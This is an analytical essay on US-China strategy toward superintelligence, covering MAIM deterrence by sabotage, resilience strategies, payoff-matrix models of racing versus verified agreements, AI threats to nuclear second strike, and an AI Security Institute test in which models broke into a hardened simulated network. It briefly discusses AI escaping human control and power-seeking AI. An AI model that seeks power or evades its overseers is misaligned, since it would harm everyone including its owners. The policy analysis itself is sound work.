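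Moving the line back would not be simple either. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that only wants a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher. Developers often cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve it considerably after the main training. Foreign spies would know even less. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at chipmaking or at large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. This would mean giving up some benefits of advanced AI, or at least waiting longer for them.

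So it matters how much warning a recursion would give. MIRI thinks it might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also say that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney compares this to Russian aircraft flying near NATO territory. Nobody has published exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down, but Russian pilots are presumably more careful than they would be if NATO countries never shot planes down.

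These examples show that a vague threat can deter an act that everyone recognises as hostile. A Russian pilot knows that he is approaching a border, but a laboratory that trains a better programming model may have competitors at home doing the same, and may have no idea that anyone considers this a provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to find out through early, mild sabotage. That could work if the laboratory noticed the sabotage, knew which activity had prompted it, and did not mistake it for the start of a war.

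### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He thinks neither America nor China could hit all of the hundreds of targets in the other's homeland that support its AI industry without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks would mostly cause delay. MIRI observes that developers can return to a saved version of a damaged model, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In two war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but MIRI has yet to see a game in which it stopped either. MIRI concedes that the sample is small.

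Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that an attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. Sabotage that only causes delay is a weak form of denial. Suppose that a bid for monopoly requires spending 10 and that success is worth 80, the value of dominance in the earlier signalling example. Sabotage makes the bid a loss on average only if it works more than 87.5% of the time. If the saboteur would also do 20 worth of damage elsewhere, whether or not the sabotage worked, the sabotage would need to work only more than 62.5% of the time. MIRI worries that a government with unreliable sabotage would be tempted to make its threat effective by widening it. A wider threat carries a much greater risk of war.

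Rehman and colleagues also argue that a country that gives up its programme out of fear loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it, so it may as well carry on. The argument is too strong if the country can keep its commercial AI and stop only the most dangerous work. It is more convincing if the country thinks its rival will continue in secret.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it isn't certain to succeed. Each attack slows the leader down and forces it to spend money on defence. A leader that ignores growing pressure and refuses to negotiate also reveals something about its intentions. They think few governments would press on under these conditions.

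The disagreement is partly about the target. Destroying an entire AI industry might mean hitting hundreds of sites, while interrupting one giant training project might mean hitting only a few. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could move the work elsewhere, rebuild, or spread the training across many places. Stopping even one project might therefore take a long campaign.

The leading country could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney recall that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might fear nuclear war now more than possible American domination later. America could strengthen that fear by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centres and concealing its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement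 on red lines and responses.

Better security could make MAIM more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, warns that covert sabotage may become infeasible as laboratories improve their defences. Only missiles would then be left, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. AI companies have strong reasons to improve their defences anyway, including to prevent theft.

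### Striking first and striking back

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and find each of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. In nuclear deterrence, for instance, a government can tell when missiles are coming and who launched them, and it can expect to have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate devastatingly. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this comparison treats MAIM as a form of retaliation. A state that disables a project before it is finished does not need to survive an attack first, or even reveal that it was responsible.

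That deals with several items on the list, but Mazarr's criticism is harder to answer. He says MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. A government that knew its missiles would survive an attack could wait to see whether an alarm was false. Under MAIM, waiting could be fatal because a rival that reached superintelligence might be able to block any later attack, so a government would have to decide early, when its information was worst.

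Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with the attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, which they regard as a working example of preemption. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and America both have them, so either would take a much larger risk by sabotaging the other.

States might still end up sabotaging each other, even if it is a bad idea. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest between America and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. If they play only once, both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. This result lends some support to MAIM as a prediction but counts against it as a recommendation.

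Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will operate at about 25%. This comes from multiplying a 70% chance that China comes to expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence, a 60% chance that it then sets American AI back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that America then backs down. On the same estimates, there is a 17% chance that China sets American AI back this far and America refuses to back down, the outcome MAIM's supporters most want to avoid.

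### Whether the fear would be well aimed

For MAIM to keep the peace, rivals have to fear the right project at the right time and stay calm about the rest. They could easily be too calm. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr also reads most reports as showing that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If these views are wrong, China might not react until it was too late, and an American government that knew this would have little to fear from trying to build superintelligence.

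Delaney's list of policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM includes making China more aware of the risks of a race to superintelligence, and more worried about them. That is sensible if the worry leads to talks. But Washington could not control how worried China became, and Chinese leaders convinced that America was close to a decisive advantage might go beyond a measured act of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a weaker state such as Russia, with little advanced AI of its own, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They give this as a reason to keep those projects open to sabotage. It also means that peace would depend on the least secure government having a usable option short of war, and on every other government leaving that option open.

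A rival could also sabotage the wrong project. The largest data centre is the easiest to find, but it may be running a commercial service while a more dangerous, unreleased model is being developed at a smaller, better-guarded one.

### Resilient Equilibrium and Rideout

Mazarr wants America to prepare to withstand advanced AI rather than attack anyone for building it. His strategy, which he calls *Resilient Equilibrium*, starts with the promises of restraint already described and adds three practical measures.

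America would put much more effort into intelligence. Its agencies would follow foreign AI programmes closely, look for early signs of misuse or loss of control, and work out who was behind any attack. Mazarr expects this work to become more important than reporting on foreign armies. America would also keep investing in AI and in putting it to use, so that it never fell decisively behind and never had cause to do something desperate.

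Resilience matters most to Mazarr. Part of it would protect the AI industry, by dispersing and concealing some facilities, defending others and building spares. The larger part would protect everyone else, through far better cybersecurity, sturdier power and water systems, training for the public, and plans for running essential services when computers fail. Mazarr thinks the most likely dangers are a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or a model that causes damage on its own. Sabotaging a Chinese data centre would do nothing about most of these.

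Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reach a similar position from the opposite starting point, the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They think an all-out race driven by this belief would itself endanger the United States. Their strategy, Rideout, aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the AI-enabled weapons that an adversary might build.

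Frelinger and Mueller propose an intelligence centre for AI and an agency to organise quick responses to new threats, according to an anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026). The review expresses doubt that new bureaucracies would speed up the work.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also published by RAND, presents resilience as a competitive advantage, even for a country that is not the first to build the most advanced AI. This could help win support for resilience in Washington, where a strategy of not racing might otherwise sound like giving up.

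| What the leading state would do about | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium | Rideout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own AI | Stay competitive, but not attempt an intelligence recursion alone | Invest enough never to fall decisively behind | Continue without staking its security on winning |
| A rival's AI | Be ready to disable a bid for monopoly | Watch it closely and promise not to attack it | Develop counters to the weapons it makes possible |
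| Its own data centres | Leave them open to inspection and sabotage | Disperse, conceal and defend them | Make them harder to disrupt |

Both camps could support stronger power grids, better defences against pandemics and more research on verification. Their sharpest practical conflict is over data centres, because a data centre exposed enough to reassure China could not survive a Chinese attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. Protection also costs money and slows development, so a country that took resilience seriously would give up a little of its lead.

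### Whose resilience reassures whom

American resilience mainly protects Americans. If America could absorb any attack, it would have less reason to strike first in a crisis, and China would have less to gain from striking. But China would still fear being helpless in five years, and that fear might grow, because China could no longer stop a well-defended American AI industry.

To be less afraid, China would need resilience of its own, including networks that American AI could not break into and nuclear forces it could not disarm. Mazarr writes of both countries gaining confidence that a sudden bid for dominance would fail. America could help by not opposing purely defensive measures in China. But defending against attacks designed by AI may take AI of similar quality. A country seven months behind could be exposed to each new kind of attack for about that long, unless it found a defence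 that did not need the latest models.

Mazarr's strategy therefore depends on the two countries staying fairly level. Yet he asks America not to fall behind, which it could achieve while pulling further ahead. He does not say what America should do if China cannot keep up.

Beijing could also misread the preparations. A government that conceals its data centres and protects its cities may be preparing to survive an attack, or to launch one and survive the retaliation. Explaining the measures in advance would help, as would starting with those that are useless for attack, such as hospital capacity and backup power. Suddenly starting to bury data centres in the middle of a crisis would look much more threatening.

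### If progress is not gradual

Mazarr is confident because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven. He argues that events in biology, scientific discovery and strategy have too many interacting causes for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. People would also have to test discoveries and build factories, so he expects that even a brilliant AI would take years to change the balance of power.

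The evidence from 2026 supports part of this. The leading Chinese models stayed within months of the American ones on most measures. Progress was uneven, and Kimi K3 was much further behind in cybersecurity than on general tests.

That unevenness is less comforting than Mazarr suggests. A rival's security could depend on a single field, even if he is right that nobody will gain an advantage in everything at once. Exploiting software flaws is among the more alarming fields in which to fall behind. Similarly, Beijing would still worry if American AI could find Chinese submarines but remained mediocre at biology.

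"Gradual" can mean that progress comes without a sudden jump, or that it is slow enough for governments to keep up. The events of 2026, when even Amodei wanted his industry to slow down, fit the first meaning much better than the second. In February, Mazarr himself expected the first serious AI-enabled threats to appear possibly within several months, but many of the protections he recommends would take years to build.

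The hardest case for both RAND strategies is an intelligence recursion, which MAIM was designed for. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold such as this could make one side fear strategic defeat, but he thinks his strategy has enough "shock absorbers" to prevent instability. Frelinger and Mueller intend theirs to work whatever course AI takes. But a country can get through a transition only if its defences improve about as fast as the threats to them, and in a recursion the threats could improve every week. Preparing early would matter a great deal, because a government that waited for proof of a recursion before strengthening its power grid would be years too late.

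## The case for a verified agreement instead of a race

Resilience may not be enough if AI begins to design its own successors. Some writers want the United States and China to avoid that situation by agreeing not to build superintelligence until they know how to do so safely. These writers argue that a race for a decisive lead would defeat its own purpose, so even a selfish government should prefer limits that each side could check.

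### Three barriers to winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions of those who support a race, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, they argue, a country that tried to win would have to avoid war with its rivals, loss of control over its AI, and the concentration of power at home.

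The first danger is war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not recognise the threat, but then it would not be racing and America would have no need to race either. America might keep its progress secret, but a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, which would require a contest so close that neither side had time for safety.

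If Katzke and Futerman are right, the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want would provoke rivals to attack. Better security wouldn't help, because rivals who couldn't steal the research would have more reason to use force.

The second barrier, loss of control, also follows from the belief in a decisive advantage. Such an advantage would probably require very rapid progress, because rivals would keep up or intervene if AI improved slowly. Researchers would then have less time to learn how to control an AI that could defeat any army, including its owner's. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use to a country that can't risk stopping when a system fails one.

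The last barrier is domestic. Whoever controlled the AI, whether a company, an agency or a single project leader, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also require speed and secrecy, so Congress and the public would have little say. Amodei's limits on domestic surveillance would address part of this danger, but only if someone could still enforce them against the people controlling the AI.

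A country has to get past all three barriers to win. If it had an 80% chance at each, it would have only about a 51% chance of getting past all three.

Rendall and colleagues describe a slightly different "triple risk", which also includes war and loss of control but whose third danger is that America could start a race and then lose it. They add that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. They consider loss of control potentially the worst of the three, since it could harm every country, including the winner. They don't treat it as certain, and cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

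### Why these writers see a trust dilemma

Supporters of a race usually think of it as a prisoner's dilemma. The post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses nuclear weapons as an example. If a bomb costs 1 unit to build and a country with the only bomb can take 2 units from its rival, each country will build one, and both will end up 1 unit worse off than if neither had.

*Against racing to AGI* sets out the AI version with the numbers below. America's score comes first in each cell and China's second.

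| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the paper, then change the scores in three steps. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, especially if rivals stole its models or sabotaged its data centres. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers and could make war less likely.

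| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| America races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

America now does best by matching China. If China holds back, America gets 5 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and each country races only if it expects the other to. A government that was certain its rival would comply with an agreement would comply too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would break the agreement anyway.

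Most of the argument depends on the last of the three steps, because after the first two a cautious government would still race. Racing alone and holding back together are both worth 3 at that point, so the government would lose nothing by racing if China held back, and would be better off racing if China raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say readers should not put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The tables therefore illustrate a judgement about racing but can't prove it, and someone who thinks America could safely win alone will still value racing alone at 4.

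The size of the scores does matter once a government is unsure what its rival will do. With the scores in the second table, America should hold back if it thinks China is more than one-third likely to do the same. In their own table, Katzke and Futerman score mutual restraint at 10 and racing alone at only 2, which lowers that threshold to about 11%. This is why they think an agreement could work even if each side could check the other only imperfectly.

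But they also assume that states see falling under a rival's power as a worst-case outcome, and a score of 0 seems too high for that. If America scored it at −50 and kept the other scores in the second table, it would have to be more than 96% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. If racing were worth −40, whether or not China raced too, and falling under China's power were still worth −50, 18% would be enough again. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about imperfect checks therefore depends on racing being almost as bad as losing.

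A rational government might race despite the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It would choose the smaller risk and build. An agreement that cut the second risk to below 10% would reverse that choice, even if Washington ignored the risk of war.

### How much shared danger it takes

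In the simplest of Philip Root's game models, which RAND published in June 2026, America and China play a single round and both choose sabotage. Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. Prospects improve only when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI, AI that doesn't do what people intend, and the spread of the technology. These dangers could give the two countries reason to cooperate on preventing that spread.

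*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), an earlier RAND paper, helps to show how much danger that might take. In its model, each country either develops AI carefully or accelerates. The first to build general AI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for accidents, misuse or war.

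A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of finishing first from one half to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same two stable outcomes as the trust dilemma.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 20%, so the gain from accelerating is 24. The table gives one country's expected score when the shared cost is 10 and when it is 40.

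| What the two countries do | Score if the shared cost is 10 | Score if the shared cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates and its rival is careful | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| It is careful and its rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |

Accelerating is always better when the cost is 10, but when it is 40, each country should do what it expects the other to do. An agreement also needs less trust when the danger is greater. At a cost of 40, a country should be careful if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will be careful too. At a cost of 100, it only needs to be more than 24% sure.

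Even extreme danger doesn't rule out a race in this model. Once one country accelerates, both bear the whole cost whatever the other does, so the other always gains 24 by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two racers created more danger than one. In the example with a cost of 40, if a second racer added more than 24 to each side's cost, each country would do best to stay careful whatever its rival did.

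Raising the value of coming second also helps. If B were 80 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would fall to 6, and a shared loss of only 10 would make careful development stable. A rival has less need to win if it can use the leader's AI and trusts the leader not to dominate it, so a promise of restraint would make an agreement easier to reach. Anthropic's plan to cut off China's access to chips and stop it from copying AI models would make an agreement harder to reach, because China would lose more by coming second.

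Repeated play usually helps rivals cooperate, since each can punish the other later for cheating. But the first general AI might end the game before either could punish the other. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier when a breakthrough is unlikely in any given round. Suppose each round lasts a year, the shared cost is 10, and each country sticks to one course. If the chance of a breakthrough is 10% a year, being careful alongside a careful rival would have to earn a country about 1.6 a year more than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it would have to earn 14 more. For now, accelerating probably earns companies more, so governments would have to change that with rewards or penalties.

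### Cheating and unequal fears

Katzke and Futerman think an agreement might need little enforcement, because no state would want to build superintelligence if it trusted the others not to, and the prospect of war would discourage cheating. *Against racing to AGI*, however, argues that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations. It finds few concrete proposals for such enforcement and suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

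The more cautious view is more convincing, because a trust dilemma exists only if both governments are sufficiently afraid. Suppose in the last example Washington puts the shared harm at 10 and Beijing puts it at 40. Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will accelerate too if it knows this, so one complacent government is enough to start a race. Trump has already rejected calls to slow down, and an agreement signed by a worried president could fail under a less worried successor.

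Other countries could also break the limits. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that were trying to build general AI, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Better algorithms may eventually let someone build superintelligence with ordinary hardware, so an agreement might only delay it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, aims to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through American and Chinese action. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project thinks that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries would regulate the most advanced AI together, so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners.

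Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear does not guarantee an agreement. America and China could both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. The payoff tables also omit this problem because they give both countries the same score for mutual restraint. In practice, there are many possible agreements, and each government will hold out for the one that suits it.

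### What the armed forces would give up

Armed forces may resist an agreement because they want many of the abilities it would limit. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because AI's military and civilian uses are too hard to separate. They would restrict only projects that aim at superintelligence. No economy depends on such projects yet, and Katzke and Futerman expect them to stand out from most civilian work. Separate agreements could cover autonomous drones, automated cyberattacks and AI that helps design biological weapons.

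*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar agreement, in which a coalition led by America and China would limit the computation used to train a model, enforce the limit by tracking AI chips, and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI.

Military tools are hard to separate from steps towards superintelligence in the next generation of models, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A limit on training that blocked progress towards superintelligence would also deny the armed forces better tools, such as those for breaking into enemy networks. Generals would be giving up tools they expect to work in exchange for protection against a danger that some of them may doubt.

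Generals would lose less by stopping if the enemy had to stop as well. A better way to find flaws in Chinese networks is worth less to America if China can soon find the same kinds of flaws in American ones. This argument is likely to appeal more to the side that is behind. An American general who expected to stay seven months ahead would see an agreement as giving up an advantage, but a Chinese general would see it as protection.

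### Whether China is racing

If China is already racing to superintelligence, Washington would need strong evidence that it had stopped. If China is not racing, an American race could create the competitor that Washington fears. *Against racing to AGI* defines a racing country as one whose main aim in developing advanced AI is to build general AI before anyone else. China could compete hard for customers and military uses without racing in this sense.

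Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on a race. They see neither the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race nor public statements and behaviour suggesting that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain if governments believe that story. *Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that anyone could download many of the leading models.

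The last of these points still holds for China. Moonshot released the weights of its best model in November 2026, which would be odd for Beijing to allow if it thought the first superintelligence would determine the balance of power. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Their conclusion is about what China says and does in public, so it doesn't rule out a secret programme, and most of the sources they cite for it date from 2025. Chinese companies have also stayed within months of the American leaders on most measures, partly by copying the Americans' models. This shows that the companies are determined to compete, but it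 is weak evidence about whether the government has made superintelligence its goal.

China could also change course quickly. Brundage and Werner argued in April 2025 that the Communist Party did not yet seem to see AI as a threat to its survival. They thought that if this changed, China could build a data centre drawing five or ten gigawatts much faster than America could. Several large nuclear reactors produce about that much power.

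On balance, the public evidence suggests that Beijing has not made superintelligence its main aim, but that could change. Trump talks about winning, but his administration has loosened some controls on selling advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced either.

### The lead a democracy would keep

Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American aim of staying ahead in technology generally, and they would give up only the race. Under an agreement, America could still have better chips, richer companies and more useful AI products than its rivals, but it would find it much harder to keep a lead in the most capable models.

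If the United States and China both stopped at the level of today's best American model, China would close the gap in ability in about seven months, assuming it trails by seven months and keeps up its pace. It might take longer without newer American models to copy. A limit on computation would preserve more of the lead than a limit on ability, because the country with better algorithms could still train a more capable model with the same amount of computation.

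Unless the agreement also limited computing power, America would keep its advantage there, and American companies could run many more copies of an equally capable model than their Chinese competitors. This could be worth a great deal even during a slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about *AI 2040*, describes economies that still double roughly every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

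Those chips would protect America if the agreement collapsed, because it could quickly pull ahead again. China would fear a collapse for the same reason, so it would probably ask for limits on America's chips or for more of its own. America would then have to decide how much of its advantage to trade for a safer agreement.

Brundage and Werner think that America should negotiate while it is still ahead. Export controls have slowed China, but in their view they only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI, so America would be bargaining with an advantage that is likely to shrink anyway. Supporters of tighter controls expect the gap to widen instead, and would think that an early agreement gave America too little in return. But if the gap did widen, Beijing might respond by starting the race that it has so far avoided.

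Some cooperation can begin before there is an agreement. Rendall and colleagues want America to share ways of keeping AI under control, much as it told the Soviet Union about electronic locks for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Brundage and Werner also support sharing lessons about safety, but they caution that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined", so sharing those lessons might give away a little of America's lead.

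## Whether an AI lead could be decisive

Most of the strategies described so far assume that the first country to build superintelligence might be able to dominate the others. To be decisive against China, which has hundreds of nuclear missiles, an American lead would have to overcome the threat of retaliation. If no lead can do that, China has less to fear and America would give up little by promising restraint.

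### Why retaliation protects a weaker state

Having some nuclear warheads that the enemy can't destroy matters much more than having more warheads than the enemy. Governments protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, by hiding, hardening or moving their weapons. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines, while Russia and China also carry missiles around on large trucks.

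In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons protect a weak state. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, but nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will probably accept more risk than one that hopes to gain something, so even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let America conquer China.

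An AI lead that isn't decisive could still help a country win a more limited war. Fearon's example is China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, they said an attacker could defeat a rival's second strike by destroying all its weapons at once, shooting down the missiles that survived, or disabling the systems that carry the launch order.

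### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and coordinate fleets of underwater drones. Winter-Levy thinks finding submarines would still be extremely difficult, because watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and rivals would interfere with them. A navy can also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines to mislead listeners, or keep its submarines close to home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy navy could follow.

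Mobile missiles on land look more vulnerable. AI can search satellite images much faster than people can, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing have given foreign analysts plenty of pictures for training their systems. But countermeasures can be simple. Lalwani suggests covering roads with netting and building dummy launchers, neither of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives more weight to what the attacker could do. A large network of radar satellites could watch the whole world in any weather, so clouds would no longer hide launchers. In some conditions the satellites might also detect the wakes of moving submarines, which underwater drones could then follow.

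Better tracking would not be enough, because an attacker would have to destroy everything at almost the same time. Suppose a rival has 110 hidden submarines and launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would then have only a 33% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% per target, the overall chance would be 90%. Real failures would probably come in clusters, since a decoy that works once may work many times. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

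Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the chance that such an attack would succeed, because nobody could rehearse it against the real targets. AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could improve military deception and become a "fog of war machine".

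### Missile defence and its cost

A missile from China or Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States. In that time a defence would have to detect the launch, track a target moving at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish the warhead from decoys and hit it. Winter-Levy cites a figure suggesting that a system could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb that arrived by sea or in a smuggler's truck. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

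Pimpale thinks the high cost of missile defense, rather than any physical limit, has protected nuclear forces so far. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the country building missiles can easily stay ahead. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the country building interceptors would have the advantage. Pimpale expects AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

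The evidence for a tenfold saving is incomplete. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, 31% to 51% of the original costs would remain, so rockets would be only two or three times cheaper. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale argues that production costs could fall because much of the price of space components comes from design and testing, and because military products carry extra costs for paperwork and security clearances.

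The example also leaves out decoys. If a decoy costs $20,000 and the defence can't tell it from a warhead, each decoy uses up a $100,000 interceptor, and the country trying to retaliate again has the cost advantage. That country's own costs might also fall. If America took five years to build a shield and China stayed seven months behind in AI, China would have equally cheap engineering for all but the first seven months.

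### Attacks on command systems

An attacker that couldn't find all the weapons might try to block the order to use them. Of the ways AI could help with this, Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible and the hardest to assess. Breaking into a rival's command network might delay retaliation long enough to hunt down its submarines and launchers. But the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to find them.

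Governments can protect their most important systems by disconnecting them from other networks and keeping backups that use different software. They can also arrange for retaliation without new orders. Each British missile submarine carries a letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

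### The Zero Energy test

AI is quickly getting better at breaking into ordinary networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes testing the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with access to the network but no passwords, and had to obtain the credentials for controlling the company's research computers.

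GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, a hardened cybersecurity test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, according to AISI, the best model had completed an easier test in only three of ten attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

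A nuclear command network would be a much harder target than Zero Energy, which had automatic protection software but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. The institute had also turned off the models' own safeguards and an important Windows defence, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

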